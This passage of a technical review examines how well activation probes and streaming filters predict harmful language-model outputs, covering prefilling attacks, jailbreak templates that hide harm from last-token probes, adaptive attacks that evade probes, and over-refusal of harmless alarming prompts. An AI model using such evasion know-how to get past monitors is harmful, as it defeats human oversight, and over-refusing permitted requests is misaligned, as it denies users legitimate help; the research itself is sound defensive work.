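Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, gave small models two prompts followed by the same human-written text, and compared the activations along that text. Any difference came from the prompts, and the part that didn't depend on the choice of text shrank roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$, where $t$ is the number of tokens since the prompt. Beyond the first layers, $\alpha$ was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. At that rate, the difference at token 1,024 is 5% to 10% of its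 size at token 16.

Xiang also proves that, under certain conditions on the architecture, the prompt's direct influence must eventually vanish, nearly in proportion to $1/t$. The proof isn't informative at the lengths tested, because its constant is too large for trained networks. It also holds only for a given response text. In normal use, the response carries information about the prompt. An answer about pesticides contains the word "pesticide", and later tokens can draw on that even if the question's direct influence has faded.

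The effect also appears in the token probabilities. Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, had the base version of Llama-3.1-8B write poems on 1,089 topics. They then recomputed each token's probability as if the prompt had asked the model to rate the poem rather than write it. In their fitted curve, the average change in probability fell from about 0.041 at the tenth token to 0.020 at the hundredth. In two of the five models tested, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, the prompt's influence did not fade completely.

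*Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (Marwah, Garimella and colleagues, 2026) tracked nine models with 1 to 13 billion parameters during text generation and combined three signals into one index: attention to the start of the prompt, distance from the state at the last prompt token, and the spread of the next-token probabilities. The index predicted declining task performance with an area under the ROC curve of 0.95 and correlated with repetition at 0.94.

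The link with repetition is partly expected, because the third signal measures predictability and repetitive text is easy to predict. The first signal is also doubtful, because models often put a lot of attention on the first token, which carries little information. Xiang found that this makes attention weights a misleading guide to the prompt's influence.

None of these studies measured harm, and a prompt's fading influence wouldn't necessarily cause it. If a system prompt tells the model to avoid a subject, that instruction may lose force over a long response. Xiang found that mildly boosting models' attention to the instructions made them follow the instructions better, although they also began to repeat them. But the influence of a harmful request would fade too, which could make the response less harmful. If the prompt is harmless, fading removes a constraint on the topic without pushing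 the text towards harm.

A response may become harmful without anything pushing it towards harm, though. Suppose each sentence is equally likely to move one step closer to unsafe content or one step away from it, and the response starts ten steps from the boundary. The chance of crossing it is 0.1% within ten sentences, 2.7% within twenty and 32% within a hundred. Random drift alone can therefore make the risk rise much faster than the length of the response. A prompt that keeps the response on topic would limit this drift, but less so as the prompt's influence faded.

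Lyu and colleagues argue that safety training barely changes the model's behavior at late positions in a response. If so, harmful text at any point can lead the model to write more of it. This would explain why a response that had become harmful stayed harmful, but not how it became harmful.

Researchers could test these ideas on long responses that became unsafe on their own. They would restart each response many times from a point shortly before the harmful content began, both with the model unchanged and with its attention to the prompt increased. If harm followed less often with the increased attention, declining attention to the prompt would be part of the cause.

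## What the prompt representation can and cannot tell

A harmless request can lead to a harmful response, and a dangerous request usually gets a refusal. A prompt probe can therefore be very good at detecting harmful requests but poor at predicting harmful responses.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested several safeguards, including a linear probe on the prompt, against 800 prompts that automated attacks had produced. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the probe blocked 514 of the 800 but prevented hardly any harmful responses, because the model would have refused nearly all of those requests anyway.

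Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, built the distinction into their system, SafeSwitch. It has one small classifier for whether the request is harmful and another for whether the model will comply, and it multiplies their estimates:

$$P(\text{unsafe response}) = P(\text{harmful request})\times P(\text{compliance})$$

This combination predicted unsafe responses with an F1 score above 85 out of 100 at the last prompt token, in the last few layers of Llama-3.1-8B. A single classifier trained directly on response safety scored at least 4 points lower.

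Han and colleagues also let the model write a few tokens before they read its state. This made compliance easier to predict but harmful requests much harder to recognise. The start of a response is good evidence of whether the model is complying, but it only adds noise to a judgment about the request, which was complete before the response began. The F1 score rose above 90 when the request classifier used the prompt and the compliance classifier used the state after three response tokens.

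The formula treats a harmful response to a harmless request as practically impossible, but Hu and colleagues found some harmful content in 8% of the responses to prompts rated safe. SafeSwitch would miss such cases because of how it is designed.

### One state, two outcomes

The model's state at the last prompt token is fixed before decoding starts. If a prompt can lead to either a harmful or a harmless response, no probe on that state can distinguish the two outcomes, because its score is the same for both.

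Using a larger classifier or reading the activations at every layer and prompt position wouldn't help, because those activations still depend only on the prompt.

The same prompt can lead to a safe response in one sample and an unsafe one in another, as the identity theft request did in the experiments of Yamaguchi and colleagues. Greedy decoding would remove this variation, apart from numerical noise. A perfect predictor could then, in principle, determine every outcome from the prompt alone, unless someone other than the model had written the start of the response.

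The obvious objection is that a useful forecast doesn't have to foresee each random draw. A probe could estimate the probability of harm, $p(x)=P(Y=1\mid x)$, and a developer could block or watch the prompts where it is high. This is correct, and the law of total variance shows how far it goes. For a prompt $X$ picked at random,

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\operatorname{Var}\big(p(X)\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[p(X)\,(1-p(X))\big]$$

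The first term comes from differences between prompts, and a perfect estimate of $p$ would account for all of it. The second comes from chance during decoding, which can lead the same prompt to different outcomes, so nothing measured from the prompt can reduce it.

Suppose that out of 100 prompts, 80 never lead to harm, 10 always do, and 10 do half the time. The average chance of harm is 0.15, so the total variance in outcomes is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. Chance in the ten uncertain prompts accounts for 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 of that, or about 20%, which no probe of the prompt can explain. A perfect probe could explain the other 80%.

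A high area under the ROC curve is not evidence that a probe can predict individual responses. With one response per prompt, the probe described above would have an area of about 0.99. If it flagged all 20 risky prompts, it would catch all of the roughly 15 harmful responses and raise about five false alarms. But among the ten uncertain prompts, it would give harmful and harmless responses exactly the same score.

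As a model becomes safer, the prompt representation can explain a smaller share of the variance in harm. Suppose that safety training eliminates harm on the ten prompts that always led to it and cuts the risk for the ten uncertain ones to 1%. Chance then accounts for 99% of the remaining variance. In general, if no prompt has a chance of harm above $\varepsilon$, then $p(1-p)\ge(1-\varepsilon)p$ for every prompt, and at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the variance is due to chance. A perfect probe would still rank the risky prompts first, with an area under the curve of 0.95, but only 1% of the responses to the prompts it flagged would be harmful.

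These figures describe the best possible probe, and published scores rarely show how close a real one comes. Han and colleagues' training data has one response label per prompt. Readers can't tell from an F1 score measured that way how much of the shortfall from 100 is due to chance and how much a better probe could recover. To separate the two, researchers would need to sample many responses to each prompt and compare the probe's estimate with the observed rate.

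The prompt state exactly determines the probability of every possible first token. If the opening largely determines whether a response is harmful, as in models with shallow safety alignment, those probabilities are a good guide to how likely harm is in ordinary use.

### Separate signals for harmfulness and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that recognising a harmful request and preparing to refuse it are two separate signals inside the model, and that they are easiest to read at different positions. The most informative requests were those the model had handled wrongly, either by accepting a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one.

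At the last token of the request, the model's representations of harmful requests it accepted were closer to those of other harmful requests. A few positions later, at the last token of the chat template, they were closer to those of harmless requests it accepted. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. The earlier representation therefore reflected whether the request was harmful, and the later one reflected whether the model would refuse it.

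Zhao and colleagues then took a direction from each position and found that pushing the activations along either one made models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two directions apart, they also asked the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. For harmless requests, pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

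The harmfulness result is the stronger evidence. A push only towards refusing wouldn't be expected to produce "Certainly", so the push must have changed how the model assessed the request. The refusal result is less informative because "No" is a typical refusing word, so the push could have produced it even if it also changed the model's assessment.

Other studies also find that models represent harmfulness and refusal partly separately. In Han and colleagues' visualisation of Llama-3.1-8B, the boundary between harmful and harmless requests was nearly at right angles to the one between refusal and compliance in the deeper layers. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found only weak similarity between harmfulness directions and refusal directions. Harmfulness also remained easier to detect than refusal during attacks spread over several turns.

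A wide angle between two directions doesn't show that they are separate mechanisms. Kwon inferred separate mechanisms from a cosine of about 0.1 between a harm direction and a refusal direction, but later retracted the conclusion. Many refusals in the data were of harmless prompts containing alarming words, which made refusal look less related to harm than it was. When Kwon varied harm and alarming words separately, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused every harmful request, with or without such words. It also refused 59% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming, compared with 8% of ordinary ones, although the two groups came from different datasets. So harmfulness seems to be the main trigger for refusal, even if the harm and refusal signals can differ.

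The information a model uses to decide whether to refuse may also vary between models. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) swapped parts of the activations between matched requests in OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Refusal depended on a narrow signal of harm, while the model's moral judgments drew on a much wider range of moral content. Removing the refusal direction cut refusals from 25% to zero but hardly changed the model's moral judgments.

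That swapping experiment used only 42 pairs of requests. In a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B, refusal instead drew on broad moral content. In GPT-OSS-20B, the model's own reasoning could change whether it refused, in either direction. For a model like that, a refusal signal at the end of the prompt could be out of date by the time the model answers.

A monitor for harmful requests should probably use the harmfulness signal, which changed little when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. On Qwen2, a detector based on this signal recognised 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. The refusal signal is closer to a prediction of what the model will do, but Zhao and colleagues describe jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, that weaken it and leave the harmfulness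 signal strong.

Other jailbreaks suppress the harmfulness signal. *HARC* (2026) plotted attacks by their effects on the harmfulness and refusal signals and found that different classes of attack occupied different regions. A monitor could therefore watch both signals and treat a strong harmfulness signal with a weak refusal signal as a warning. But this could only work for attacks that change the prompt.

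### Why prefilling doesn't affect a prompt monitor

Since prefilling can't change the prompt state, the open question was whether models that go along with a supplied opening had represented the request as harmful in the first place. Kwon tested this on four small chat models, using the same short affirmative opening for each:

| Model | Refusals, no opening | Refusals, supplied opening | Harm score where the model complied | Harm score, harmless prompts |
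|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.975 | 0.055 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% | 0.981 | 0.048 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.958 | 0.044 |
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8B | 100% | 0% | 0.907 | 0.122 |

A failure to recognise the requests as harmful can't explain why the models complied, because the harm scores were 0.91 to 0.98. The scores also can't show why the models still refused a few requests, because there were too few refusals.

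Kwon therefore tried a weaker, noncommittal opening, after which Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 harmful requests and complied with 29. The harm score now weakly predicted which ones it would refuse, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.63 to 0.72. The length of the request and its number of alarming words predicted no better than chance. So the prompt state carries some information about how easily an opening can overturn a refusal, though the estimate is rough because there were only 70 requests.

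**Where the refusal fails.** To find where in the response the opening has its effect, Kwon added the harm direction back into the model's activations at different positions. The experiment covered the supplied opening and the next 18 tokens:

- Adding the direction over the whole stretch raised refusals from 3% to 41%.
- Adding it over the first half was just as effective, at 42%.
- Over the second half it achieved only 6%, even at double strength.
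- At a single position, where the response proper began, it achieved 9%.

The outcome therefore depends on several early tokens, not just the first. Among these, the direction had to be added at the positions of the supplied words, because adding it only to the tokens the model wrote itself restored at most 3% of refusals.

Almost any large disturbance might break a harmful continuation, so these experiments need controls. In one comparison, the harm direction restored 48% of refusals, while random directions of the same size restored 14% on average. The harm direction therefore has a real effect, but a good part of it isn't specific to harm. Kwon also replaced the whole state at the start of the response with an average state from harmful requests or from harmless ones. Refusals returned to 100% in both cases, so this result is evidence only of disruption.

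Kwon tested another intervention with a cleaner control, first measuring the average difference between the model's states early in normal refusals and early in responses that followed the supplied opening. Adding that difference to new prefilled responses restored 74% of refusals, while adding random vectors of the same size restored none.

Kwon tested whether the supplied opening actively suppresses a safety mechanism or the model simply continues the text it was given. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, blocking attention from the early response tokens to the supplied words reduced harmful content from 51% to 18% of responses and raised refusals from 3% to 24%. Blocking an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt had almost no effect.

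Kwon then repeated this with the base model, which has no trained refusal to suppress. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, but stayed at 64% in the control. In a 7-billion-parameter base model, it fell from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% in the control. The supplied opening thus works mainly because language models ordinarily tend to continue a text as it began. Safety training seems to make refusal slightly more likely once the opening's influence is cut.

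Kwon concludes that prefilling can't affect a monitor that reads the prompt. In the main test, the probe flagged every harmful request and none of the ordinary instructions. That result measures only how well the probe separates those two sets of prompts.

The probe was much worse at separating harmful from harmless requests when their wording differed from its training data, so an attacker who cannot evade it by prefilling the response may still do so easily by rewording the request. Its average score was 0.97 on harmful requests from AdvBench, the benchmark it was trained on, but only 0.49 on unsafe prompts from XSTest, which are written in a different style. When Kwon added a second source of harmful requests to the training data, the XSTest average rose to 0.89, but the share of harmless prompts flagged because they sounded dangerous also rose, from 12% to 64%.

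The models were also small, and most of the interventions used only two of them. In checks on larger chat models, the same opening cut refusals from 98% to 24% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium. The probe still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in both. However, blocking attention didn't clearly restore refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, so the explanation of how the opening works may not apply to larger models.

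A monitor keeps this protection only if it reads the model's state before the response opening supplied by the attacker. Software can process the prompt and that opening as one input. A monitor that reads the state at the last token of that input would be reading from the opening, so the attacker would control part of the monitor's input.

Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, studied defences that use activations like these to decide whether to intervene, and reported that prefilling got past them. In November 2026, Mitra withdrew the paper's empirical results, including that one, because of errors in the evaluation code. The remaining theoretical argument is that a defence which intervenes only when the activations at one layer look unusual will miss any attack that makes them look normal. This is true almost by definition, and alone it doesn't establish that prefilling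 is such an attack.

### Harmful requests that the last token hides

Prompt probes can also fail before decoding begins, because the evidence of harm may be at a different position in the prompt from the one the probe reads. The last token would be an especially good position to read if harmful responses originated at the end of the prompt.

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, present causal evidence for this. They paired each harmful request with a nearly identical harmless one, for example by replacing "bomb" with "book". They ran both through a model and then copied some of the activations $M$ from the harmless run into the harmful one. The effect of the swap is

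$$\text{IE}(M)=\lvert P_{\text{harmful}}-P_{\text{harmless}}\rvert-\lvert P^{*}_{\text{harmful}}(M)-P_{\text{harmless}}\rvert$$

where each $P$ is a distribution over the next token, the star marks the run with copied activations, and the bars stand for the total difference between two distributions. A positive value means that the swap moved the model's prediction towards the harmless one. In six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the effect was by far the largest for the final quarter of the prompt's tokens, and it appeared mainly in the late layers.

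Much of this pattern could come from the architecture. The model computes the next token at the last position, and the late layers have few attention steps left to bring in information from other positions. Swapping late activations at the end of the prompt should therefore have a large effect for any pair of prompts, whether they differ in harm or only in topic.

Another result raises doubts about the method. Replacing every activation in a layer with those from the harmless run should make the prediction match that run, because the later layers receive the same input. Ganguli and Moraffah report doing this, but they found almost no effect in the middle layers and a negative one in the last layer, so their swaps must have differed in some way from the description. The study also measured only the next token, not whole responses, which makes it weak evidence about where harmful responses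 originate.

Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, shows what a probe can miss by reading only the end of the prompt. Doda took the released SafeSwitch probe for Llama-3.1-8B, trained similar ones for two other models, and tested them on harmful requests in two forms. In one, the request stood alone. In the other, it was wrapped in a jailbreak template, such as a role-play scenario. Doda also tried a method that follows the model's state across the whole user message. The results, in percent, were:

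| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests flagged, last token | 95.0 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| Wrapped requests flagged, last token | 72.2 | 86.9 | 63.6 |
| Wrapped requests flagged, whole message | 98.1 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Harmless prompts flagged, last token | 23.0 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Harmless prompts flagged, whole message | 9.5 | 15.0 | 6.0 |

The harmless prompts came from XSTest and touched on sensitive subjects. The last-token probes already flagged many of them, so lowering the threshold to catch more wrapped requests would have caused even more false alarms. Larger probes didn't solve the problem either. Probes with sixteen times as many internal dimensions raised detection of wrapped requests to 78.0% for Llama, hardly changed it for Mistral and lowered it to 55.7% for OLMo.

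Doda then ran the same probes at earlier positions. In the missed prompts where the original request could be located, the probe always gave a high score somewhere within the request. For Llama, the peak score within the request averaged 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the last token.

This is only weak evidence that the probe detected the harm and then stopped detecting it. Doda could locate the request in only 35% to 55% of the missed prompts. More importantly, the probes also gave a high score somewhere in every harmless XSTest prompt, so a peak within a harmful request means little.

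The whole-message method is better evidence that the information was there. Doda compressed the state at each token to 64 numbers and fitted two simple statistical models of how these states follow one another, one on harmful prompts and one on harmless prompts. For a message with states $z_1,\dots,z_T$, the score is

$$s=\frac{1}{T}\Big[\log p_{\text{harm}}(z_{1:T})-\log p_{\text{benign}}(z_{1:T})\Big]$$

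A positive score means the sequence looks more like a harmful prompt than a harmless one. Doda set the threshold using only direct requests, with no jailbreaks. The method recovered 90% to 95% of the wrapped requests that the last-token probes had missed, and it raised fewer false alarms.

The method may partly have recognised the templates instead of the requests inside them. None of the harmless test prompts was wrapped in a template, so the results don't show how often the method would flag a harmless request in a role-play scenario.

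Reblitz-Richardson's measurements may explain why the last position can lose information. Near the end of the template, where the model switches to its answer, activations varied along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions in four models, compared with more than 33 at positions within the text in the three models compared. Activations with so few effective dimensions can still separate plain harmful requests from harmless ones, as the high scores of ordinary probes show, but they have less room for details of a long and misleading prompt.

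Doda's misses are different from decoding failures, because the evidence was in the prompt before the model wrote anything. The variance formula can be extended to keep the two apart:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid h]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(p(X)\mid h)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[p(X)(1-p(X))\big]$$

The first term is what the best probe of the last token's state could explain. The second is information in the prompt but missing from that state. The third is again chance during decoding.

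In the example with 100 prompts, suppose that jailbreak templates make the ten prompts that always lead to harm indistinguishable at the last token from ten that never do. The best probe of that token would then explain only 41% of the variance. A method that used the whole prompt could explain another 39%, which the probe misses because it reads only the last token. Neither could explain the remaining 20%.

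Recovering the middle part is harder when the attacker knows about the monitor. Alotaibi and Ahmed trained a last-line check of this kind on Vicuna-7B, an older chat model. Their middle-layer probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an area under the ROC curve of 0.93. When the attack could adapt to the probe, it kept the prompts' scores within the range of harmless prompts, and the probe blocked none of them. Doda's method hasn't been tested against an adaptive attack.

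## How often harm arises after the prompt has been read

A probe that reads only the prompt cannot predict the results of random sampling during decoding, but this limit matters in practice only if a substantial share of failures depends on that randomness. "How often" can mean at least three things, each with a different denominator and each needing different data.

Harm may begin late in the response:

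$$\text{late-onset share}=\frac{\text{unsafe responses that open with a substantial safe stretch}}{\text{all unsafe responses}}$$

To measure how often harm arises after the prompt has been read, researchers need a representative sample of a model's unsafe responses, with the point where the harm begins marked in each. They also have to define "substantial", for example as one full sentence.

The same prompt may lead to both outcomes:

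$$\text{mixed-prompt share}=\frac{\text{prompts with both safe and unsafe responses in } n \text{ tries}}{\text{all prompts tried}}$$

This requires many responses to each prompt under fixed settings, but no onset labels.

Or a check may have passed the prompt as safe:

$$\text{missed-prompt share}=\frac{\text{unsafe responses whose prompt the check passed}}{\text{all unsafe responses}}$$

This requires the prompts that people actually send, the check's verdict on each, and a separate safety label for each response.

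A failure can count towards one of these shares but not the others. If the check flags a dangerous request that always gets a disclaimer and then harmful detail, only the late-onset share goes up. If a flagged request gets an immediately harmful answer once in a hundred tries, only the mixed-prompt share goes up. Prefilling attacks succeed more than 90% of the time on several models, but those rates don't measure any of the three shares, because the attacker chose the opening of the response.

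### Where harm begins

Researchers who build filters for streaming text have marked where harm begins in several collections of responses. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a test set in which people marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence. The team had them mark sentences rather than tokens because annotators rarely agree on individual tokens, and it dropped responses with inconsistent labels. Ant Group's AI Security Lab built another collection, SingStreamBench, for its *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026).

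| Collection | Size | Method | Where the harm is |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineHarm, from *From Judgment to Interference* | 12,837 harmful responses | A language model labels sentences, and content words in harmful sentences count as harmful | Harmful words spread roughly evenly |
| Test set from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | 813 responses, plus 569 with reasoning | People mark the earliest unsafe sentence | First sentence in 91% of the 813 |
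| Test set from *NExT-Guard* | 300 responses | People mark unsafe tokens | A plotted curve, without figures |
| SingStreamBench, from the *SingProbe Technical Report* | 210 examples checked by hand, 2,428 in the larger version | A language model judges the text up to the end of each sentence | Depends on the construction |
| Training set of Lenin and colleagues | 478,532 responses, safe and unsafe | A judge model quotes the first unsafe passage | After some safe text in 2.2% of unsafe responses |

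Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) report the 91% figure in *Predict, Don't React*, where they tested their own filter on the 813 responses. About 73 of the responses therefore began with at least one safe sentence.

Differences in what each group counted explain most of the apparent conflict between these figures and the finding in *Kelp* that only 1.25% of samples had their first harmful word among the first ten tokens. For example, a response might begin "Of course, here is a simple plan for getting into your neighbour's flat unnoticed." An annotator working by sentence would mark this first sentence. A judge asked to quote the unsafe passage might quote the whole sentence, which puts the onset at the first token. A model asked for the first harmful word might pick "unnoticed", well past the tenth token. Kavumba and colleagues similarly note that the marked sentence in the Qwen data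 usually starts with neutral words, so they count a filter as on time if it reacts before the sentence ends.

Studies even define "sentence" differently. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of about 61,500 full and partial conversations around the earliest unsafe sentence. Their software ends a "sentence" at every comma as well as every full stop, so the pieces average about ten tokens. Harm in the second piece could therefore fall within what the Qwen annotators would call the first sentence. The dataset also can't be used to estimate how often harm naturally starts late, because the researchers deliberately took many of the partial responses from close to the onset.

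The curve in *NExT-Guard* shows the onset's relative position, which is its token number divided by the length of the response. An onset at token 20 is 40% of the way through a 50-token response but 2% of the way through a 1,000-token one. The paper uses relative positions to show whether a filter reacts too early, but they don't show how many safe sentences came before the onset.

Harmful words are spread evenly through the responses in FineHarm, which is evidence that harm often begins early. Responses to harmful prompts average 21 sentences, and the labelling model marked 46% of those sentences as harmful. If harmful sentences are about as common in the first tenth of a response as elsewhere, roughly half of these responses or more must have turned harmful within about two sentences. The even spread does not show that harm is as likely to begin late as early, because it covers all harmful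 words, and a response that is harmful from start to finish also has them everywhere.

This estimate is only as accurate as the labels. The Ant Group researchers inspected FineHarm by hand and found substantial noise, partly because the harmfulness of a word depends on its context. The dataset's filtering also suggests that the labels are noisy. Its makers kept a response only if its sentence labels agreed with its overall label, and the number of benign responses fell from 29,564 to 16,245. Unless they removed some for other reasons, the labelling model had found a harmful sentence in nearly half of the responses labelled benign overall.

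SingStreamBench does not show how often harm naturally arises late in a response, because researchers constructed its late-onset examples. According to the *SingProbe Technical Report*, most unsafe responses in existing safety datasets turn harmful near the start. A filter could therefore score well by reacting to the request or the first few words, without locating the harm. To test for this, the researchers made some late-onset examples by having a language model write background information or a disclaimer and placing it before an existing unsafe response. For others, they combined one unsafe question with up to three safe ones, so that safe answers came first.

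The share of late onsets in the finished benchmark therefore depends on how many such examples the researchers chose to make. If they had made twice as many, the share would have risen without any change in how models behave. The safe opening and the harmful part also come from different texts, so the examples don't show how a model moves from safe to harmful text on its own.

SingStreamBench's labelling method could still be useful for natural responses. A language model checks the first sentence alone, then the first two together, and so on, stopping when the text so far is unsafe as a whole. This can locate harm that arises only from several sentences together, which labelling each sentence separately would miss.

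The Qwen figure is the most direct evidence that late onset is uncommon, but it probably understates how often late onset occurs, because the team dropped responses on which annotators disagreed, and annotators are most likely to disagree about gradual drift. Lenin and colleagues likewise assigned no onset to responses on which their two judges disagreed.

Many collections also rely on models that don't refuse and so tend to start answering at once. The Qwen Team got unsafe responses for its training data from base models, because safety-trained models rarely produce them. FineHarm used an uncensored version of Llama.

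Safety training could greatly change the late-onset share. Suppose a model without it gives 1,000 harmful answers, 20 of them with a late onset. If training prevents 99% of the immediate failures but only half of the late ones, about 10 of each remain, and the late-onset share rises from 2% to about 50%. Training that mostly affects the first few tokens could well have this effect. For an ordinary safety-trained model, the closest estimate may be the earlier one based on experiments by Kazdan and colleagues, in which 7% to 38% of harmful responses would have opened with a refusal. That rough range is compatible with a late-onset share well above 2%.

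### How often one prompt gives both outcomes

If each response to a prompt is unsafe with probability $p$, independently of the others, then $n$ responses include both outcomes with probability

$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

In the worked example, $p$ was 0.9%. Over 100 samples, the chance that all are unsafe is negligible, and the chance that all are safe is $0.991^{100}$, or about 0.405. So the prompt gives at least one unsafe response, and counts as mixed, with a probability of about 60%. The table gives the chance of at least one unsafe response for this prompt and for two safer ones:

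| Chance per response | 10 samples | 100 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 8.6% | 60% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% |

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) instead studies how many samples it takes to get the first unsafe response. Under the same assumptions, that number follows a geometric distribution with mean $1/p$. For the worked example, the mean is 111 samples and the median is 77. If the chance of an unsafe response is one in a million, the mean is a million samples, so a test with ten responses per prompt will almost certainly produce no unsafe responses. The paper's method therefore aims to predict, for a new prompt, a number of responses that will very probably all be safe.

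The mixed-prompt share can't be interpreted without $n$, the number of responses sampled per prompt. Softmax gives every token some probability, so unless the software cuts off the least likely tokens, any prompt could produce both a safe and an unsafe response given enough samples, and the share would approach 100% for every model as $n$ grows.

An average failure rate also isn't enough to work out how often harm arises after the prompt has been read. Suppose one model has a 0.9% chance of giving an unsafe response to any prompt. After 100 samples per prompt, about 60% of prompts will have produced both safe and unsafe responses. If a second model has a 90% chance on 1% of prompts and no chance on the rest, its average is also 0.9%, but only 1% of prompts will have produced both. A prompt probe could help much more with the second model, because its failures are concentrated on a few prompts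 that the probe could learn to recognise.

Interest in this kind of failure grew in 2023, when researchers found that changing only the decoding settings could draw harmful answers from open-weight chat models that refused by default. Such tests often combined the effect of changing the settings with the effect of repeating the prompt, because trying many settings also means taking many samples. Chouldechova and colleagues criticised one such comparison.

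Larsen used the same five seeds at each temperature, so the effect of temperature can be separated from the effect of the number of tries. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of harmful requests whose label changed among the five responses rose from 5.1% at the lowest temperature to 23.6% at the highest. Over all twenty responses, the share was 27.3%.

That last figure depends on the judge model. With a different one, the label changed for 32% of requests: 14.3% of all requests were substantially unstable, and the other 17.7% changed label only occasionally. Neither figure exactly measures the share of mixed prompts, because a change from partial to full compliance counts even if both responses were unsafe.

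*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports results from 10,000 responses per request at temperature 1. With a single greedy response per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests in StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. After 10,000 samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

With so many samples, even rare mistakes by the judge matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 7,400 harmless responses would produce the 74% figure even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The true figure is probably well above 1.6%, but finding out how far above would require reading the flagged responses.

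Taking more samples can also change which model looks safer. In the same study, a Llama model at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but this no longer held after 1,000 samples per request. This can happen when one model fails often on a few requests and the other fails rarely on many. For example, a model that has a 50% chance of failing on each of 5% of requests, and never fails on the rest, will fail on about 2.5% of requests when each is sampled once and on at most 5% however many samples are taken. A model with a 0.1% chance of failing on each request will look much safer in a single-sample test, but with 1,000 samples per request it will fail at least once on about 63% of them.

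*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how much the measured success rate depends on the method of judging answers, even with 100 samples per request. The researchers sent each of 50 unchanged requests 100 times. A keyword check, which counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, found at least one success for every request. Reading the answers by hand reduced this to about 42% of requests. Some answers without a refusal phrase were incoherent text containing words from the request.

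Like the 115-try rates for prefilling, this figure doesn't determine the chance of harm per response, and the paper warns against reading it that way. A rate of 42% could come from a 0.54% chance on every request, or from a 5% chance on 42% of requests and none on the rest. The second case would produce about four times as many harmful responses overall.

Two other studies repeated fixed prompts and found failures that short tests had missed. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), harmful responses occurred at every temperature tested, and the estimated failure rate rose from near zero before levelling off. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), all the models scored well in a shallow test, and for several of them most prompts produced no failures.

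The first of these studies concludes that shallow testing systematically underestimates the risk. It does underestimate the chance of at least one failure over many uses, but it doesn't systematically underestimate the failure rate itself. With three responses per test and a true rate of 0.9%, about 97% of tests will find no failure and estimate the rate at zero. The other 3% will estimate it at 33% or more, so the average estimate over all tests is still 0.9%. A single response to each of many prompts can therefore give a good estimate of the average rate, but it can't identify the risky prompts or measure the mixed-prompt share.

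While preparing safety training for Qwen3-4B, the Qwen Team sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt in the WildJailbreak training set and kept only the prompts with mixed outcomes. That left 13,700 examples with the model's reasoning mode on and 6,700 with it off. The team doesn't report how many prompts it started with, so readers can't calculate the share of prompts with mixed outcomes.

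About twice as many examples passed the filter with reasoning on as with it off, which fits Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that different chains of thought can lead to different outcomes. The added text may also contribute, because if the judge also reads the reasoning, it has more material to mark as unsafe.

### How often the prompt looked safe

Estimates of the share of harmful responses that answer prompts not counted as harmful range from zero to almost a quarter. Kavumba and colleagues trained their filter on four public datasets and note that every unsafe response in them came from an unsafe prompt. In FineHarm, which draws on one of the same sources, 160 of the 12,837 harmful responses (1.2%) answered prompts that did not count as harmful. In the human-labelled data of Hu and colleagues, the share was 23%.

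These numbers mostly reflect the mix of prompts. The makers of FineHarm wanted more harmful responses, so they had an uncensored model answer thousands of prompts, many of them from a set of jailbreaks. Each harmful answer to a harmful prompt lowered the missed-prompt share. Let $\pi$ be the share of prompts that a check flags, $r_f$ the rate of unsafe responses to flagged prompts, and $r_p$ the rate for prompts that it passes. Then

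$$\text{missed-prompt share}=\frac{(1-\pi)\,r_p}{(1-\pi)\,r_p+\pi\,r_f}$$

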